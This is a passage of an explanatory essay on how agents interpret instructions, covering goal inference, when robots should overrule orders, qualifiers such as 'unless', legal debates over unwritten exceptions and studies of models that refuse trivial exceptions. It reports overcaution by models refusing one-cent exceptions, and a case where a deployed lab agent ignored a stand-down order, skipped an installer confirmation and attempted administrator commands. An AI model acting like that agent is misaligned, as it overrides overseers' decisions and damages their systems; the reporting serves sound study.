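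*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents BALI, a more recent system that doesn't need a fixed list of goals. It is designed for a robot that helps someone cook. A language model suggests what the person might be making and revises its suggestions as they work. In each of 967 simulated cooking sessions, the person expressed preferences such as "sweet" and "breakfast" and prepared one of 30 recipes.

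When it asked no questions, BALI took an average of 4.90 unnecessary steps per session, compared with 11.40 for a large language model that chose the robot's actions directly and 13.44 for a system that inferred goals only from conversation. BALI's best guess was right only 57.5 per cent of the time, but asking roughly two questions per session raised this to between 75 and 79 per cent, depending on the language model. Giving BALI the list of 30 recipes reduced its unnecessary steps to 1.92 per session, even without questions. Much of the difficulty therefore came from not knowing which goals were possible.

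The simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds. Ghose and colleagues ran only three trials with a real robot and members of their own research group. In one, a participant asked for "something quick" and started making a smoothie, and the robot began blending before it had fetched all the ingredients.

Language-model agents usually interpret requests without any explicit calculation of this kind. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated tasks in which the request left out requirements that the agent could discover by exploring. The best model passed only 48.3 per cent. Both researchers work at Labelbox, which sells data and testing services to AI developers and so has an interest in showing that models need improvement.

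*AssistanceZero* (2025) suggests that training may contribute to the problem. Developers often train models on people's ratings of individual replies, which gives a model little incentive to ask questions or allow for several possible goals. The study instead trains an assistant that helps a user build in the video game Minecraft and has to infer what the user wants to build along the way.

### When inference conflicts with an order

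Agents at the higher levels of the Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy infer what someone wants, and they could also use that inference to overrule the person. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied when this would help in *Should Robots be Obedient?* In their model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take an action, and the robot can obey or do something else. Both want the same outcome, but only the person knows how much each feature of it matters. The person usually gives good orders, and serious mistakes are less likely than small ones.

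If the person always gave the best possible order, the best robot would always obey. If the person makes mistakes and the robot's model is correct, the robot can do better than always obeying by estimating the person's preferences from all their orders so far. Any single order might be a mistake, but a hundred orders give a good idea of what the person cares about, so the robot can recognise mistakes. As it learns, it becomes less obedient, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. The more erratic the person is, the more the robot eventually gains from overruling them, but the longer it takes to learn their preferences.

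The researchers then gave robots incorrect models of the person. A robot that used maximum likelihood, which chose the preferences that best explained the orders, was unaffected by a wrong assumption about how error-prone the person was. But a robot whose model left out features the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient than it needed to be but still did better than one that always obeyed.

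Suppose a pharmacist always sends the van by a slow road because the fast one passes a school at the end of the school day. If the van's model includes only time and fuel, the van can explain these orders only as mistakes, and it may eventually take the fast road. More orders won't fix this, because the model can't represent the real reason. If the model also included schools, low bridges and noise, the van would have more ways to explain the orders, and so more reason to follow them.

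Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. A robot that uses maximum likelihood should obey nearly any order if it is the first one it receives, because some set of preferences will usually explain a single order. The robot can therefore obey every order during a trial period and check whether it would have obeyed each one if it had come first. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably incomplete, and it should continue to obey. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this improved the results of robots whose models lacked features and didn't harm the others.

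The case for overruling people also depends on the person knowing their own preferences, making mistakes at random and giving many orders, and on the robot's action in one round not affecting the next. A van that receives its first instruction about a closed street has no earlier ones to compare it with. People's mistakes also tend to follow patterns. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who looks only a few steps ahead and heads for a small reward because the larger one is too far away to notice. A robot that expects only random mistakes will conclude that the person values the two rewards about equally. In the study's tests, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more harm than the irrationality itself.

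Hong and Bhatia (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in specially constructed cases, even a small error in the model of a person can make the inferred preferences wrong by any amount. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the preferences grows at most in proportion to the error in the model, so improving the model should help.

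Agents can also read too much or too little into what people do. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares a robot that mistakes ordinary behaviour for a deliberate lesson with one that mistakes a deliberate lesson for ordinary behaviour. It proves that the first robot always does worse, which is a reason for agents to avoid reading too much into behaviour.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that missing a signal can leave a person unable to correct a robot. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes and have two blocks left to place. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top.

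Suppose the robot initially gives A a probability of 20 per cent, and the person, who wants A, puts a block at the side. This is the only good move for A but one of two equally good moves for B, so the probability of A rises only to 33 per cent. B is still more likely, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes B. If the person had put their block on top, the robot would have been certain that they wanted B. The person therefore can't get A whatever they do, and the same is true whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below one-third.

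A robot would do better if it expected people to choose moves that make their goal clear. It would reason that someone who wanted B would have put the block on top, so putting it at the side must mean A. The proof assumes a highly rational person and, for every goal, a clear signal that takes no extra effort to give. Real instructions may not offer such signals, but a robot could still give an explicit correction much more weight than its earlier guess. Remaining uncertain also helps. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) found that a robot that is uncertain what a person wants has a reason to let that person switch it off, provided the person is reasonably rational.

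Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. An obedient robot can still infer what an incomplete instruction meant, such as which red key someone wants, because doing so doesn't overrule anyone.

To depart from explicit words, an agent needs stronger evidence, such as a sign that the person who gave the instruction didn't know a relevant fact. At Mill Street, the van has good reason to think that the pharmacist didn't know about the barrier. It would have no such evidence if the pharmacist had looked at an accurate map and chosen the slower road. In that case, the van's model is more likely to be missing something, and the van should take the slower road.

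## What should an agent make of "if possible", "only", "carefully" and "unless"?

An instruction giver who foresees a change of circumstances can add a qualifier, a word or clause that limits or adjusts the instruction. If the pharmacist says "Take Mill Street unless it is closed", the van has less to infer about what the pharmacist would want at a barrier. The table sorts qualifiers by what they change.

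| What the qualifier changes | Example | What the van should do |
|---|---|---|
| When the instruction applies ("if", "while") | "While children are leaving the school, keep below 15 km/h." | Look for children before reaching the school, keep looking while passing it, and speed up only once they have gone. |
| What it exempts ("unless", "except") | "Take Mill Street unless it is closed." | Plan to use Mill Street, and choose another route on learning that it is closed. |
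| How strictly it binds ("if possible", "about") | "Arrive by noon if possible." | Aim for noon, arrive later only if something more important prevents it, and tell the pharmacist. |
| How to do it ("carefully") | "Carry these vials carefully." | Work out what could damage the vials, then brake and corner gently. |
| What it is for ("in order to") | "Park by the ramp so that the patient can reach the hatch." | Stop with the hatch facing the ramp, at a height and distance the patient can manage. |
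| How far it extends ("only", "nothing else") | "Hand over the insulin and nothing else." | Keep every other parcel on board, even one with the patient's name on it. |

Grammar is a poor guide to what these words do. "If possible" usually marks a soft constraint, even though it looks like a condition. A van that treated it as a condition might calculate that it could reach the patient by noon at twice the speed limit, and conclude that the deadline was strict. "Possible" here means possible without giving up anything more important. The opposite mistake is to treat "if possible" as "if convenient" and make no effort. The leeway that "about" gives also depends on context. A van told to stop about two metres from a gate can normally stop a metre closer, but not if the gate swings outwards.

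"Only" causes two kinds of trouble. First, it can be unclear which word it limits. "Only deliver the parcel to the patient" could mean that nobody else may receive the parcel, that the patient should receive nothing else, or that the van should make no other stops. A speaker would make the meaning clear by stressing a word, but a written message has no stress. The van can often avoid the problem by satisfying all three readings at once. Second, "if" and "only if" point in opposite directions:

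- "Enter the yard if the gate is open" requires the van to enter when the gate is open.
- "Enter the yard only if the gate is open" forbids the van to enter when the gate is closed, but doesn't require it to enter when the gate is open.

"Don't enter the yard unless the gate is open" means the same as the second instruction.

### How a purpose changes an action

An agent can use an instruction's stated purpose to work out which of many possible actions the instruction giver wants. Di Eugenio, in *Understanding Natural Language Instructions*, compares "Place a plank between two ladders" with the same sentence followed by "to create a simple scaffold". The first allows the plank to go anywhere between the ladders, but the second requires the agent to put it where it can serve as a scaffold. Similarly, an agent told to cut a square in half can do so in infinitely many ways, but if the purpose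 is to "create two triangles", it must cut along a diagonal.

Di Eugenio collected 101 purpose clauses from a book on wall coverings and two craft magazines. In about 95 per cent of them, performing the action, or a series of actions that includes it, achieves the purpose, as when someone flips a switch to turn on a light. In the others, the action only makes the purpose possible. For example, unscrewing a protective plate doesn't expose the box behind it until someone also takes the plate off. An agent has to work out whether it must do anything more to achieve the purpose. A van that flashes its lights to warn a cyclist does both at once, but a van that goes to the depot to collect insulin still has to collect it when it arrives.

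A purpose can also reveal what the instruction giver believes. "Go into the other room to get the urn of coffee" makes sense only if the urn is in the other room, so the listener can infer that it is. A van sent to the depot to collect insulin can infer that the pharmacist expects the insulin to be there. An empty shelf is evidence that the pharmacist was mistaken, and the van shouldn't report success just because it reached the depot.

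"Make sure" is another example. A repair manual tells readers to tug on each wire to make sure it is secure, and Di Eugenio points out that a reader who finds a loose wire should also fix it. Similarly, a van told to "Make sure the patient at number 12 has this medicine by noon" would be treating "make sure" as "check" if it phoned at noon, learned that the patient had no medicine and did nothing more.

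Sometimes an action conflicts with its stated purpose, as when someone asks for a cut parallel to the side of a square to create two triangles. Di Eugenio's method could detect such a conflict but not resolve it. A van would face a similar problem if the pharmacist told it to take the ring road to save time and the ring road was jammed.

*Doing What You're Told* (Webber, Badler and colleagues, 1992) describes AnimNL, a University of Pennsylvania project to turn written instructions into animations of people at work. The system attached a purpose to every action, so an animated figure would grasp an urn in order to carry it. The researchers found that without purposes they couldn't decide what a figure should do, or even how it should move. This also explains why "carefully" means so little by itself. Carrying vials carefully means avoiding jolts, while carrying insulin carefully also means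 keeping it cool.

The meaning of "or" can depend on an instruction's purpose. A recipe says "Steam 2 minutes or until mussels open", and a logical reading would let the cook stop after two minutes with every mussel still closed. According to Webber and colleagues, the two minutes are an estimate of how long the mussels usually take to open. The cook should wait that long before looking, because lifting the lid lets the steam out, then allow a little more time and throw away any that stay closed. "Wait five minutes or until the nurse comes out" is harder to interpret, because the five minutes could be an estimate of when the nurse will appear or a limit on how long the van may keep other patients waiting.

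Because a qualifier can come at the end of an instruction, Webber and colleagues had their figures process a whole step before starting to act. The user had to mark where each step began and ended. Even after processing the whole step, a figure sent to the kitchen for an urn may not be able to identify the urn until it gets there. Di Eugenio, Levison and colleagues (1994) therefore argue in *Instructions, Intentions and Expectations* that a system can't finish interpreting its instructions before it acts, because its understanding may have to change as the task proceeds.

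### What warnings assume about the reader

A warning is more informative than "carefully" because it names something to avoid. Vander Linden and Di Eugenio, in *A Corpus Study of Negative Imperatives in Natural Language Instructions*, studied when writers choose "do not" over phrases such as "be careful not to". They searched about four megabytes of recipes, repair manuals and other instructions, and classified 239 warnings. For each one, they judged whether the writer expected readers to deliberately take the action it warned against, and whether readers would know that the action was bad. The table shows the 165 warnings they agreed on.

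| Wording | Reader might do it deliberately | Reader might do it without noticing | Reader knows it is bad | Reader doesn't know it is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do not" | 61 | 45 | 3 | 103 |
| "Be careful not to" and similar | 0 | 59 | 32 | 27 |

Writers usually use "do not" to tell readers something new, such as that sanding an old vinyl floor can release asbestos. They use "be careful not to" for things readers would never do on purpose, such as burning the garlic.

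The two kinds of warning call for different responses. If the pharmacist says "Do not leave the insulin in the sun", the van can remove that option from its plans. If the pharmacist says "Be careful not to crush the vials", the van has to change how it loads and drives, and check the vials along the way. It probably has no option to remove, because no sensible plan includes crushing them.

The researchers did the classifying themselves and expected a pattern like this. After correcting for chance, they agreed only moderately on whether a reader might act deliberately. The warnings also came from texts for human readers, whose writers left out dangers any human would recognise. A pharmacist probably wouldn't tell a courier to keep a paper bag out of a puddle, so a self-driving van shouldn't assume puddles are harmless because nobody warned against them.

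### "Unless" as a default rule

"Take Mill Street unless it is closed" doesn't specify how much the van has to find out before it sets off. One way to make the instruction precise is default logic, which Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, developed for reasoning with incomplete information. A default rule has three parts:

(prerequisite : justification) / conclusion

The agent must believe the prerequisite. It doesn't need any evidence for the justification, which only has to be consistent with everything else it believes. If both requirements hold, the agent may draw the conclusion. The pharmacist's instruction becomes:

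(the van is going to number 12 : Mill Street is open) / take Mill Street

The van may therefore take Mill Street as long as nothing it knows implies that the street is closed. "Take Mill Street only if you have checked that it is open" is stricter, because it moves "Mill Street is open" to the left of the colon, where the van must establish it. The two instructions differ only when the van has no information about whether the street is open.

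| What the van knows | "Unless it is closed" | "Only if you have checked that it is open" |
|---|---|---|
| The street is open | It may go | It may go |
| Nothing either way | It may go | It must check first |
| The street is closed | It chooses another route | It chooses another route |

Suppose Mill Street is closed on one morning in 200, and turning back takes the van ten minutes. Going without checking then adds an average of three seconds per trip, so a one-minute check isn't worthwhile. But suppose the pharmacist says "Give the patient the penicillin unless they are allergic to it". The sentence has the same form, but a van that treated it as a default rule would hand over the penicillin whenever it had no record of an allergy, even if nobody had ever asked. The pharmacist almost certainly wants somebody to check.

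The word "unless" therefore doesn't settle which side needs evidence. The harm a mistake would do is often a better guide than which answer is more probable. Antoniou, in a tutorial on default logic, gives the example of a court, which assumes that an accused person is innocent unless there is evidence to the contrary. It does so because a different assumption could have disastrous results, not necessarily because most accused people are innocent.

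Like McCarthy's circumscription, Reiter's logic lets new information cancel a conclusion. When the van detects the barrier, it should give up its belief that it can use Mill Street and anything it inferred from that belief, such as an estimated arrival time of 11:40. To do this, it needs a record of which conclusions came from defaults.

Default rules also make exceptions easy to add. Antoniou uses a default rule to represent a German law under which the authorities usually expel foreigners who have committed a crime. A separate rule exempts political refugees, so a legislator could add another exempt group without rewriting the default. A pharmacist could add a rule about market days in the same way.

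### "Unless" as "weak until"

Default logic deals with what an agent should conclude from its present information. Temporal logic, which engineers use to specify how a system should behave over time, offers another way to formalise the instruction. Let *M* mean that the van keeps to the Mill Street route, and let *C* mean that the street is closed. The instruction can be written with an operator called "weak until":

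*M* W *C*

This formula is true in either of two cases:

- *M* is true at every moment.
- *C* becomes true at some moment, and *M* is true at every moment before that.

The operator is called weak because *C* never has to happen. An ordinary "until" requires *C* to happen eventually, so the van would violate its instruction on any day the street stayed open.

| What happens | Does it satisfy *M* W *C*? |
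|---|---|
| The street stays open and the van keeps to the route. | Yes |
| The street stays open and the van takes the back lane. | No |
| The street closes and the van takes the back lane. | Yes |
| The street closes and the van waits at the barrier all day. | Yes |
| The street closes and the van throws the parcel into a river. | Yes |

Once the street closes, neither the formula nor the original sentence requires anything more. "Unless" releases the van from one instruction without replacing it, so the van has to choose between the lane, the barrier and the river based on other instructions or the purpose of the delivery. The pharmacist could add "in which case take the back lane", but the same gap would reappear if the lane were closed too.

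The two formalisations also differ if the street closes for five minutes and then reopens. The closure ends the obligation for good under "weak until", but under the default rule the obligation returns as soon as the van no longer believes that the street is closed. The default rule is probably closer to what the pharmacist wants from a route instruction. But the obligation in "Wait here unless the nurse waves you on" should end at the first wave and not return when the nurse lowers their arm.

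The default rule depends on the information the van has, while *M* W *C* depends on what happens in the street. If a map wrongly shows a closure and the van takes the lane, it has followed the default rule but violated the formula. The default rule is therefore more useful to a van deciding where to go, and the formula to an engineer checking a complete record of the journey.

### Is a list of exceptions complete?

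Suppose the pharmacist says "Take Mill Street unless there are roadworks, flooding or a street market", and the van comes to a fallen tree across the road. The tree is probably an exception if the three items are only examples, but not if the list is complete.

Lawyers have maxims for both readings. *Expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, "the expression of one thing excludes the other", supports treating the list as complete. So does the full version of the saying "the exception proves the rule", which holds that stating an exception confirms the rule in all other cases. If the pharmacist named three exceptions, they presumably meant the instruction to apply otherwise.

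By contrast, *ejusdem generis*, "of the same kind", applies when a list ends in general words. If the pharmacist had added "or any other obstruction", the tree would be an exception because it physically blocks the road, as the listed items do, but slow traffic probably wouldn't be. Under an older, broader maxim, *cessante ratione legis cessat ipsa lex*, a law stops applying when the reason for it no longer holds. That could create exceptions that nobody wrote down, for cases unlike anything on the list.

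The maxims alone can't settle a dispute, because each side can cite one. Wording sometimes helps, since "such as" and "for example" introduce examples, while "only" and "nobody else" show that a list is complete. Where the wording doesn't help, the van can consider whether the pharmacist could have listed every case. The pharmacist could easily name everyone who may receive a parcel, so "Give it to nobody except the patient or the nurse" is probably complete. A list of things that might block a street is probably only a set of examples, because the pharmacist couldn't name them all.

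The purpose of the exceptions also matters. If they loosen a safeguard, treating them as examples could expose the patient to the harm the pharmacist wanted to prevent. But a wrong guess delays the van by only a few minutes if the exceptions just let it leave a route chosen for convenience.

Databases often use the same reasoning as *expressio unius*. Under the closed-world assumption, which Antoniou notes can be expressed as a set of default rules, a program treats anything missing from its records as false. This works for a timetable, because a train that isn't listed presumably doesn't run, but it works badly for a van's list of closed streets, which leaves out any street that closed after the last update.

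### An agent that ignored an order to stand down

In default reasoning, a specific rule normally overrides a general one. Birds usually fly but emus don't, so an agent should conclude that a particular emu can't fly. People expect the same of instructions, and would be surprised if "Use your initiative" cancelled "Don't touch the red button".

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a language-model agent that got this wrong. The agent handled daily operations for a research laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and could run commands on its computer without approval. Its guidelines required it to ask first about "anything you're uncertain about", but also included the instruction "Be resourceful before asking". No guideline covered installing software or gave one instruction priority over another.

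The incident developed as follows:

1. The head of the laboratory asked two agents about a new software tool. The first recommended installing it immediately, but the second, which had an oversight role, objected.
2. The head agreed to wait. The oversight agent told the first agent to "stand down" on the installation, and the first agent acknowledged the order.
3. About six hours later, the head forwarded a social media thread about the tool for discussion, and asked the first agent whether it had any insights from the day. The agent presented the tool as the solution to a configuration problem.
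4. The head replied "continué", meaning that the agent should keep talking. The agent wrote that it would install the tool "with your approval", and started in the same turn.
5. When the installer asked for confirmation, the command failed. The agent ran it again with an option that skipped the question. This installed 107 unwanted components and overwrote the list of the agent's original 17 skills.
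6. The agent then installed another package for the whole system and tried to run a command as administrator, which the computer blocked. The head noticed and told it to stop.

The escalation took about twelve minutes. The oversight agent found and removed the system-wide package the next day, but the other damage was discovered only several days later, during a full investigation.

Cuadros and Maiga call this a "directive weighting error", meaning a general instruction to be proactive outweighed a specific prohibition. The qualifiers in the guidelines offered little protection. "Anything you're uncertain about" applies only if the agent recognises its uncertainty, so it has no effect when the agent is confident but wrong. "Before asking" means the agent should first try to solve a problem itself, but it doesn't permit a solution that somebody has already rejected.

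In a later interview, the agent's explanation was that the tool's benefits "surely invalidates the previous 'stand down' order". The researchers don't treat this as reliable evidence of why it acted, because a model can generate a plausible account afterwards. But the explanation illustrates a mistake about when an instruction ends. The order would stand until the head of the laboratory changed the decision. Good publicity for the tool was a reason to ask for a new decision, but the agent acted as if the decision had already changed.

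One case can't show how often this happens or what caused it. Easy access to commands and contradictory guidelines may be enough to explain it, and models sometimes resolve conflicting instructions badly without outside influence. The agent had also favoured the tool from the start. Cuadros built and operated the system and took part in the incident, although the account relies mainly on system logs. No similar case was recorded during about two weeks of earlier operation with the same access.

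Cuadros and Maiga recommend using software to enforce important refusals. A block on installing that tool would have stopped the agent at step 4, however it interpreted "continué".

### Writing every exception into the text

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) uses software to enforce the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents. On this view, "ambiguity in Agent Instructions is itself a defect", and a rule with valid exceptions should list them. If an agent runs into a rule that is too broad, a developer should correct the rule rather than rely on the agent to guess what was meant.

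ContextCov first splits a file into separate instructions, keeping the headings above each one. If "Use pytest" appears under "Backend" and then "Testing", a language model rewrites it as a rule about backend tests. Other models then turn each rule into a check, and developers can edit the checks before using them. Some checks block forbidden commands before they run, while others inspect the agent's code or the structure of the project. Rules that require judgement about a programmer's intent produce only warnings.

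When a rule is ambiguous, ContextCov applies the strict reading. If the rule is "Use pnpm" (pnpm is a program that installs software packages), it blocks three rival programs everywhere in the project, even if the developer meant to exclude only one of them or meant the rule for only one folder. Sharma accepts that this will sometimes block legitimate work, because a developer will notice an unnecessary block but may not notice a violation.

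Sharma tested ContextCov on 300 programming problems from 12 software projects. The same coding model worked with the instruction file alone, with feedback from a second language model acting as a critic, or with feedback from ContextCov.

| Result | Instructions alone | With a critic | With ContextCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final code passed ContextCov's checks | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Final code satisfied the critic | 29.2% | 50.3% | 30.1% |
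| Problem solved | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 461 seconds | 422 seconds |

ContextCov's own checks produced the headline score of 88.3 per cent, and the agent had received feedback from those same checks while it worked. The critic rated code written with ContextCov hardly better than code written from the instructions alone. Each kind of feedback mainly improved performance on the test it came from.

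The share of problems solved is a more independent measure. The agent solved 13 more problems overall with ContextCov than with instructions alone, so strict enforcement didn't generally hinder it. Most of the gain came from two large projects. In the project with the most checks, the agent solved three of six problems without ContextCov and none with it, though six problems are too few to show that the checks were responsible.

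Sharma estimated how often the checks were wrong by running them on the projects' existing code and having people review a sample of 384 apparent violations. About 83 per cent were real, so roughly one in six was a false alarm. If the same rate applied to blocked actions, blocking would be worthwhile as long as a false block did less than about 4.8 times as much harm as a real violation. But the sample came from existing code, and Sharma doesn't report how often the checks wrongly block agents at work.

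The experiment also didn't test the strict treatment of ambiguity very directly. A language model wrote the instruction files from existing project documents, and Sharma focused on rules clear enough to enforce. Files that people write themselves may contain more phrases such as "prefer". For example, Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, has an instruction file with a rule to "prefer" one way of writing certain operations over another. ContextCov can generate a check that reports every use of the other way. This treats a soft constraint much like a firm one unless the developer gives it a low severity.

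Strict interpretation suits a coding project because a wrongly blocked agent can usually wait while a developer edits the file. It suits the van less well, because if "Take Mill Street" blocked every other road, the van would wait at the barrier until the pharmacist rewrote the instruction, and the patient might miss a dose. The pharmacist could reduce the risk by listing exceptions in advance, but McCarthy's puzzle-solver could always think of another one. Strict interpretation makes more sense for "Give the insulin to nobody except the patient", because the pharmacist can name every permitted recipient and the van can take the parcel back if the patient isn't there.

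## When should an agent make an exception that nobody wrote down?

Suppose the pharmacist tells the van, "Open the hatch to nobody except the patient", and that evening a mechanic at the depot needs to open the empty hatch to mend its hinge. The instruction forbids this, but no pharmacist would want the van to refuse, and hardly any would think to write an exception for repairs. This is an unwritten exception, a case the instruction covers but the person who gave it would probably exempt. Other cases are harder, because the exception leaves somebody worse off or because the person asking for it might be lying.

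### Vehicles in the park

Legal philosophers have argued about such cases since 1958, largely using one imaginary rule. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) considered a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes is less clear. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. Logic can't settle the debatable cases, because roller skates don't come labelled as vehicles or non-vehicles. Somebody has to take responsibility for deciding, and a sound decision draws on some idea of what the law ought to be.

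Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that purpose matters in the core as well. People can exclude a noisy car without thinking only because every likely purpose of the rule, such as quiet or safety, leads to the same answer. Fuller then imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park. Neighbours who think it an eyesore object that the rule forbids vehicles. The truck is in perfect working order, so it is as clearly a vehicle as any car, but on its pedestal it makes no noise and endangers nobody.

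The example is a little less decisive than it looks, because the neighbours have a reasonable case if the council made the rule to protect the park's appearance. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, most legal theorists seem to side with Hart, though the reviewer ended up agreeing with Fuller.

Fuller's other example is a law that imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. Police arrest a passenger who has nodded off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. They also arrest a man who has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but hasn't yet fallen asleep. Only the passenger has broken the law as written, but Fuller suggests that a judge could free the passenger and fine the other man while staying faithful to the law.

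Reading the law by its purpose narrows it in the passenger's case and widens it in the other man's. An agent usually needs weaker evidence to widen a prohibition than to narrow one, because narrowing removes a protection. If the pharmacist forbids the van to leave parcels on doorsteps, it does little harm for the van to avoid windowsills too.

Fuller's explanation of easy cases also suggests a test for an agent that doesn't know why a rule exists. The agent can list the rule's plausible purposes and check whether they all lead to the same answer. The pharmacist's rule about the hatch may exist to prevent theft, protect patients' privacy or keep medicine from people it could harm. None of these is at stake when the hatch is empty, so the van can safely let the mechanic open it. The memorial truck wouldn't disturb the park's quiet or endanger anyone, but it might spoil the park's appearance,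 so an agent guarding the park should be less sure about allowing it.

In another kind of exception, the rule's purpose does apply, but something else matters more. An ambulance that drives into the park to reach a dying man brings the noise and danger the rule is meant to prevent. Whoever allows it has to weigh the walkers' safety against the man's life. A hard constraint rules out this kind of weighing, although an agent must still work out which cases the constraint covers.

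This leaves a loophole, because an agent can present a trade as an interpretation. It might reason that the hatch rule exists to get medicine to patients, so opening the hatch for a helpful neighbour respects the rule. The van can guard against this by checking whether opening the hatch could cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent. That harm is possible when the van opens the hatch for a neighbour, but not when the hatch is empty.

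### How people weigh text against purpose

Hart and Fuller relied on their own intuitions about parks, while Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020) tested other people's in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*. In their first study, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant owner who banned dogs after one had run about, jumped and barked. The story gave the owner's reason, which was to avoid bothering customers. Each volunteer considered four of eight visitors and judged whether each one had broken the rule, then rated from 1 to 7 whether each animal or object was a dog and whether it bothered customers.

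| What the customer brought | Said it broke the rule | "It was a dog" | "It bothered customers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in a realistic pig costume | 98% | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Misbehaved dog | 96% | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Quiet dog that looks like a toy | 90% | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| Guide dog | 48% | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Stuffed dead dog | 44% | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| Robot dog | 27% | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Cat | 23% | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| Goldfish | 7% | 1.4 | 2.2 |

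Both text and purpose affected the judgements, but text had a larger effect. Each extra point on the "dog" scale multiplied the odds of seeing a violation by 1.57, compared with 1.30 for each extra point on the "bothered" scale.

Volunteers gave the quiet dog and the guide dog almost the same ratings on both scales, yet 90 per cent thought the quiet dog broke the rule and only 48 per cent thought the guide dog did. The owner's words and purpose don't explain the gap. A likely explanation is that the ban is harder on a customer with a guide dog, who may not be able to eat out without it, than on one who can leave a pet at home. Some volunteers may also have known that the law often protects guide dogs.

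These volunteers were mostly young, and the researchers found them through social media, but other studies had similar results. In *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy*, participants compared pairs of possible vehicles, and both the wording of the park rule and the intention behind it influenced which vehicle they thought was the worse violation. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (2022) reports a survey in 15 countries in which people tended to follow a rule's letter over its spirit, though how strongly they did so varied greatly. Legal experts followed the letter more closely than laypeople.

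People may also think of purpose differently than lawyers do. In *Purposes in Law and in Life*, Almeida et al. found that people take a law's purpose to be the practice it serves now, regardless of what its makers intended. For example, a pharmacist might have told the van to deliver before noon because the depot used to close early, but patients may since have planned their doses around that delivery time. A van given only the original reason would wrongly conclude that the deadline no longer mattered.

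The restaurant study covered whether a customer had broken the rule, but not what anyone should do about it. A waiter might agree that a customer broke the rule by bringing in a quiet dog, but still serve them.

### One cent over the limit

DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, asked people and language models what they would do in ten scenarios, each with a policy and a case that violates it. Each scenario had six versions. In one scenario, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake tells the shopper not to pay more than $10, and the cheapest flour costs between $10.01 and $25. In December 2024, 303 people in the United States each answered one randomly chosen version of every scenario, so each version received about fifty answers. The table gives some of these people's answers.

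| Policy | Case | People who made an exception |
|---|---|---|
| Pay no more than $10 for flour | It costs $10.01 | 92.3% |
| Stop at a red light | Someone has fainted up ahead, and the road is otherwise empty | 83.3% |
| Give immediate food aid only to families with an income of $150 a month or less | The family's income is $151 | 79.1% |
| Accept returned shirts only in their original condition | The shirt was already torn when the customer received it | 72.7% |
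| Deliver pizza only within 10 miles | The customer lives 10.01 miles away | 59.6% |
| Deliver pizza only within 10 miles | The customer lives 25 miles away | 9.4% |

The researchers gave the same scenarios to thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The models mostly refused to make exceptions, however small the violation. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people did in all sixty versions, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google DeepMind's in 48. OpenAI's o1, a model designed to reason before answering, refused to take back the torn shirt because it wasn't in its original condition.

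In six scenarios, including the flour and the pizza, the six versions vary the size of the violation. In three others, they vary the reason for it. For example, an airline customer with a ticket that doesn't allow changes wants to fly home early to say goodbye to a father who is leaving for a holiday in one version and for a hospice in another. Overall refusal rates don't distinguish between a model that is bad at judging size (treating one cent like fifteen dollars) and one that is bad at judging what matters to people (treating a hospice like a holiday).

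All thirteen models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones. The results are good evidence of a tendency in that generation of models. Anyone planning to deploy a 2026 model in customer service would need to run the scenarios again.

The test's format may also exaggerate the models' rigidity. Each answer had to begin with yes or no, and the researchers recorded only that first word. In one reply, GPT-4o declined to buy the flour at $10.01 but added that the shopper should tell the friend about the price. A considerate person with a phone might do roughly the same, but the reply counted as a refusal. The human participants also had to choose yes or no. The refusal rates therefore don't distinguish an agent that would simply leave without the flour from one that would text the friend first.

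### Can a model learn when to bend?

DiSorbo and colleagues tried three ways of making the models' decisions more like people's. For each version, they measured the gap between the percentage of people who refused and the percentage of model answers that were refusals, then averaged the gaps.

They first told models to apply an ethical theory, which hardly helped. GPT-4o still refused to spend the extra cent, whichever theory it used. When it considered consequences, it said the friend might be upset about the cent. When it considered duties, it said it had a duty to follow the friend's instruction, and when it considered virtues, it said overspending would be a minor breach of integrity.

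Asking a model to reason step by step did only slightly better. With GPT-4o-mini, it reduced the average gap from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

The third method was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples. The researchers trained some models only on people's yes-or-no answers to a single scenario, and others on the answers together with people's explanations. They also used the nine other scenarios to test the models trained on explanations.

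| Training | Average gap, GPT-4o | Average gap, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 points | 37.4 points |
| Yes or no only | 29.3 points | 16.2 points |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 points | 21.9 points |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 points | 15.8 points |

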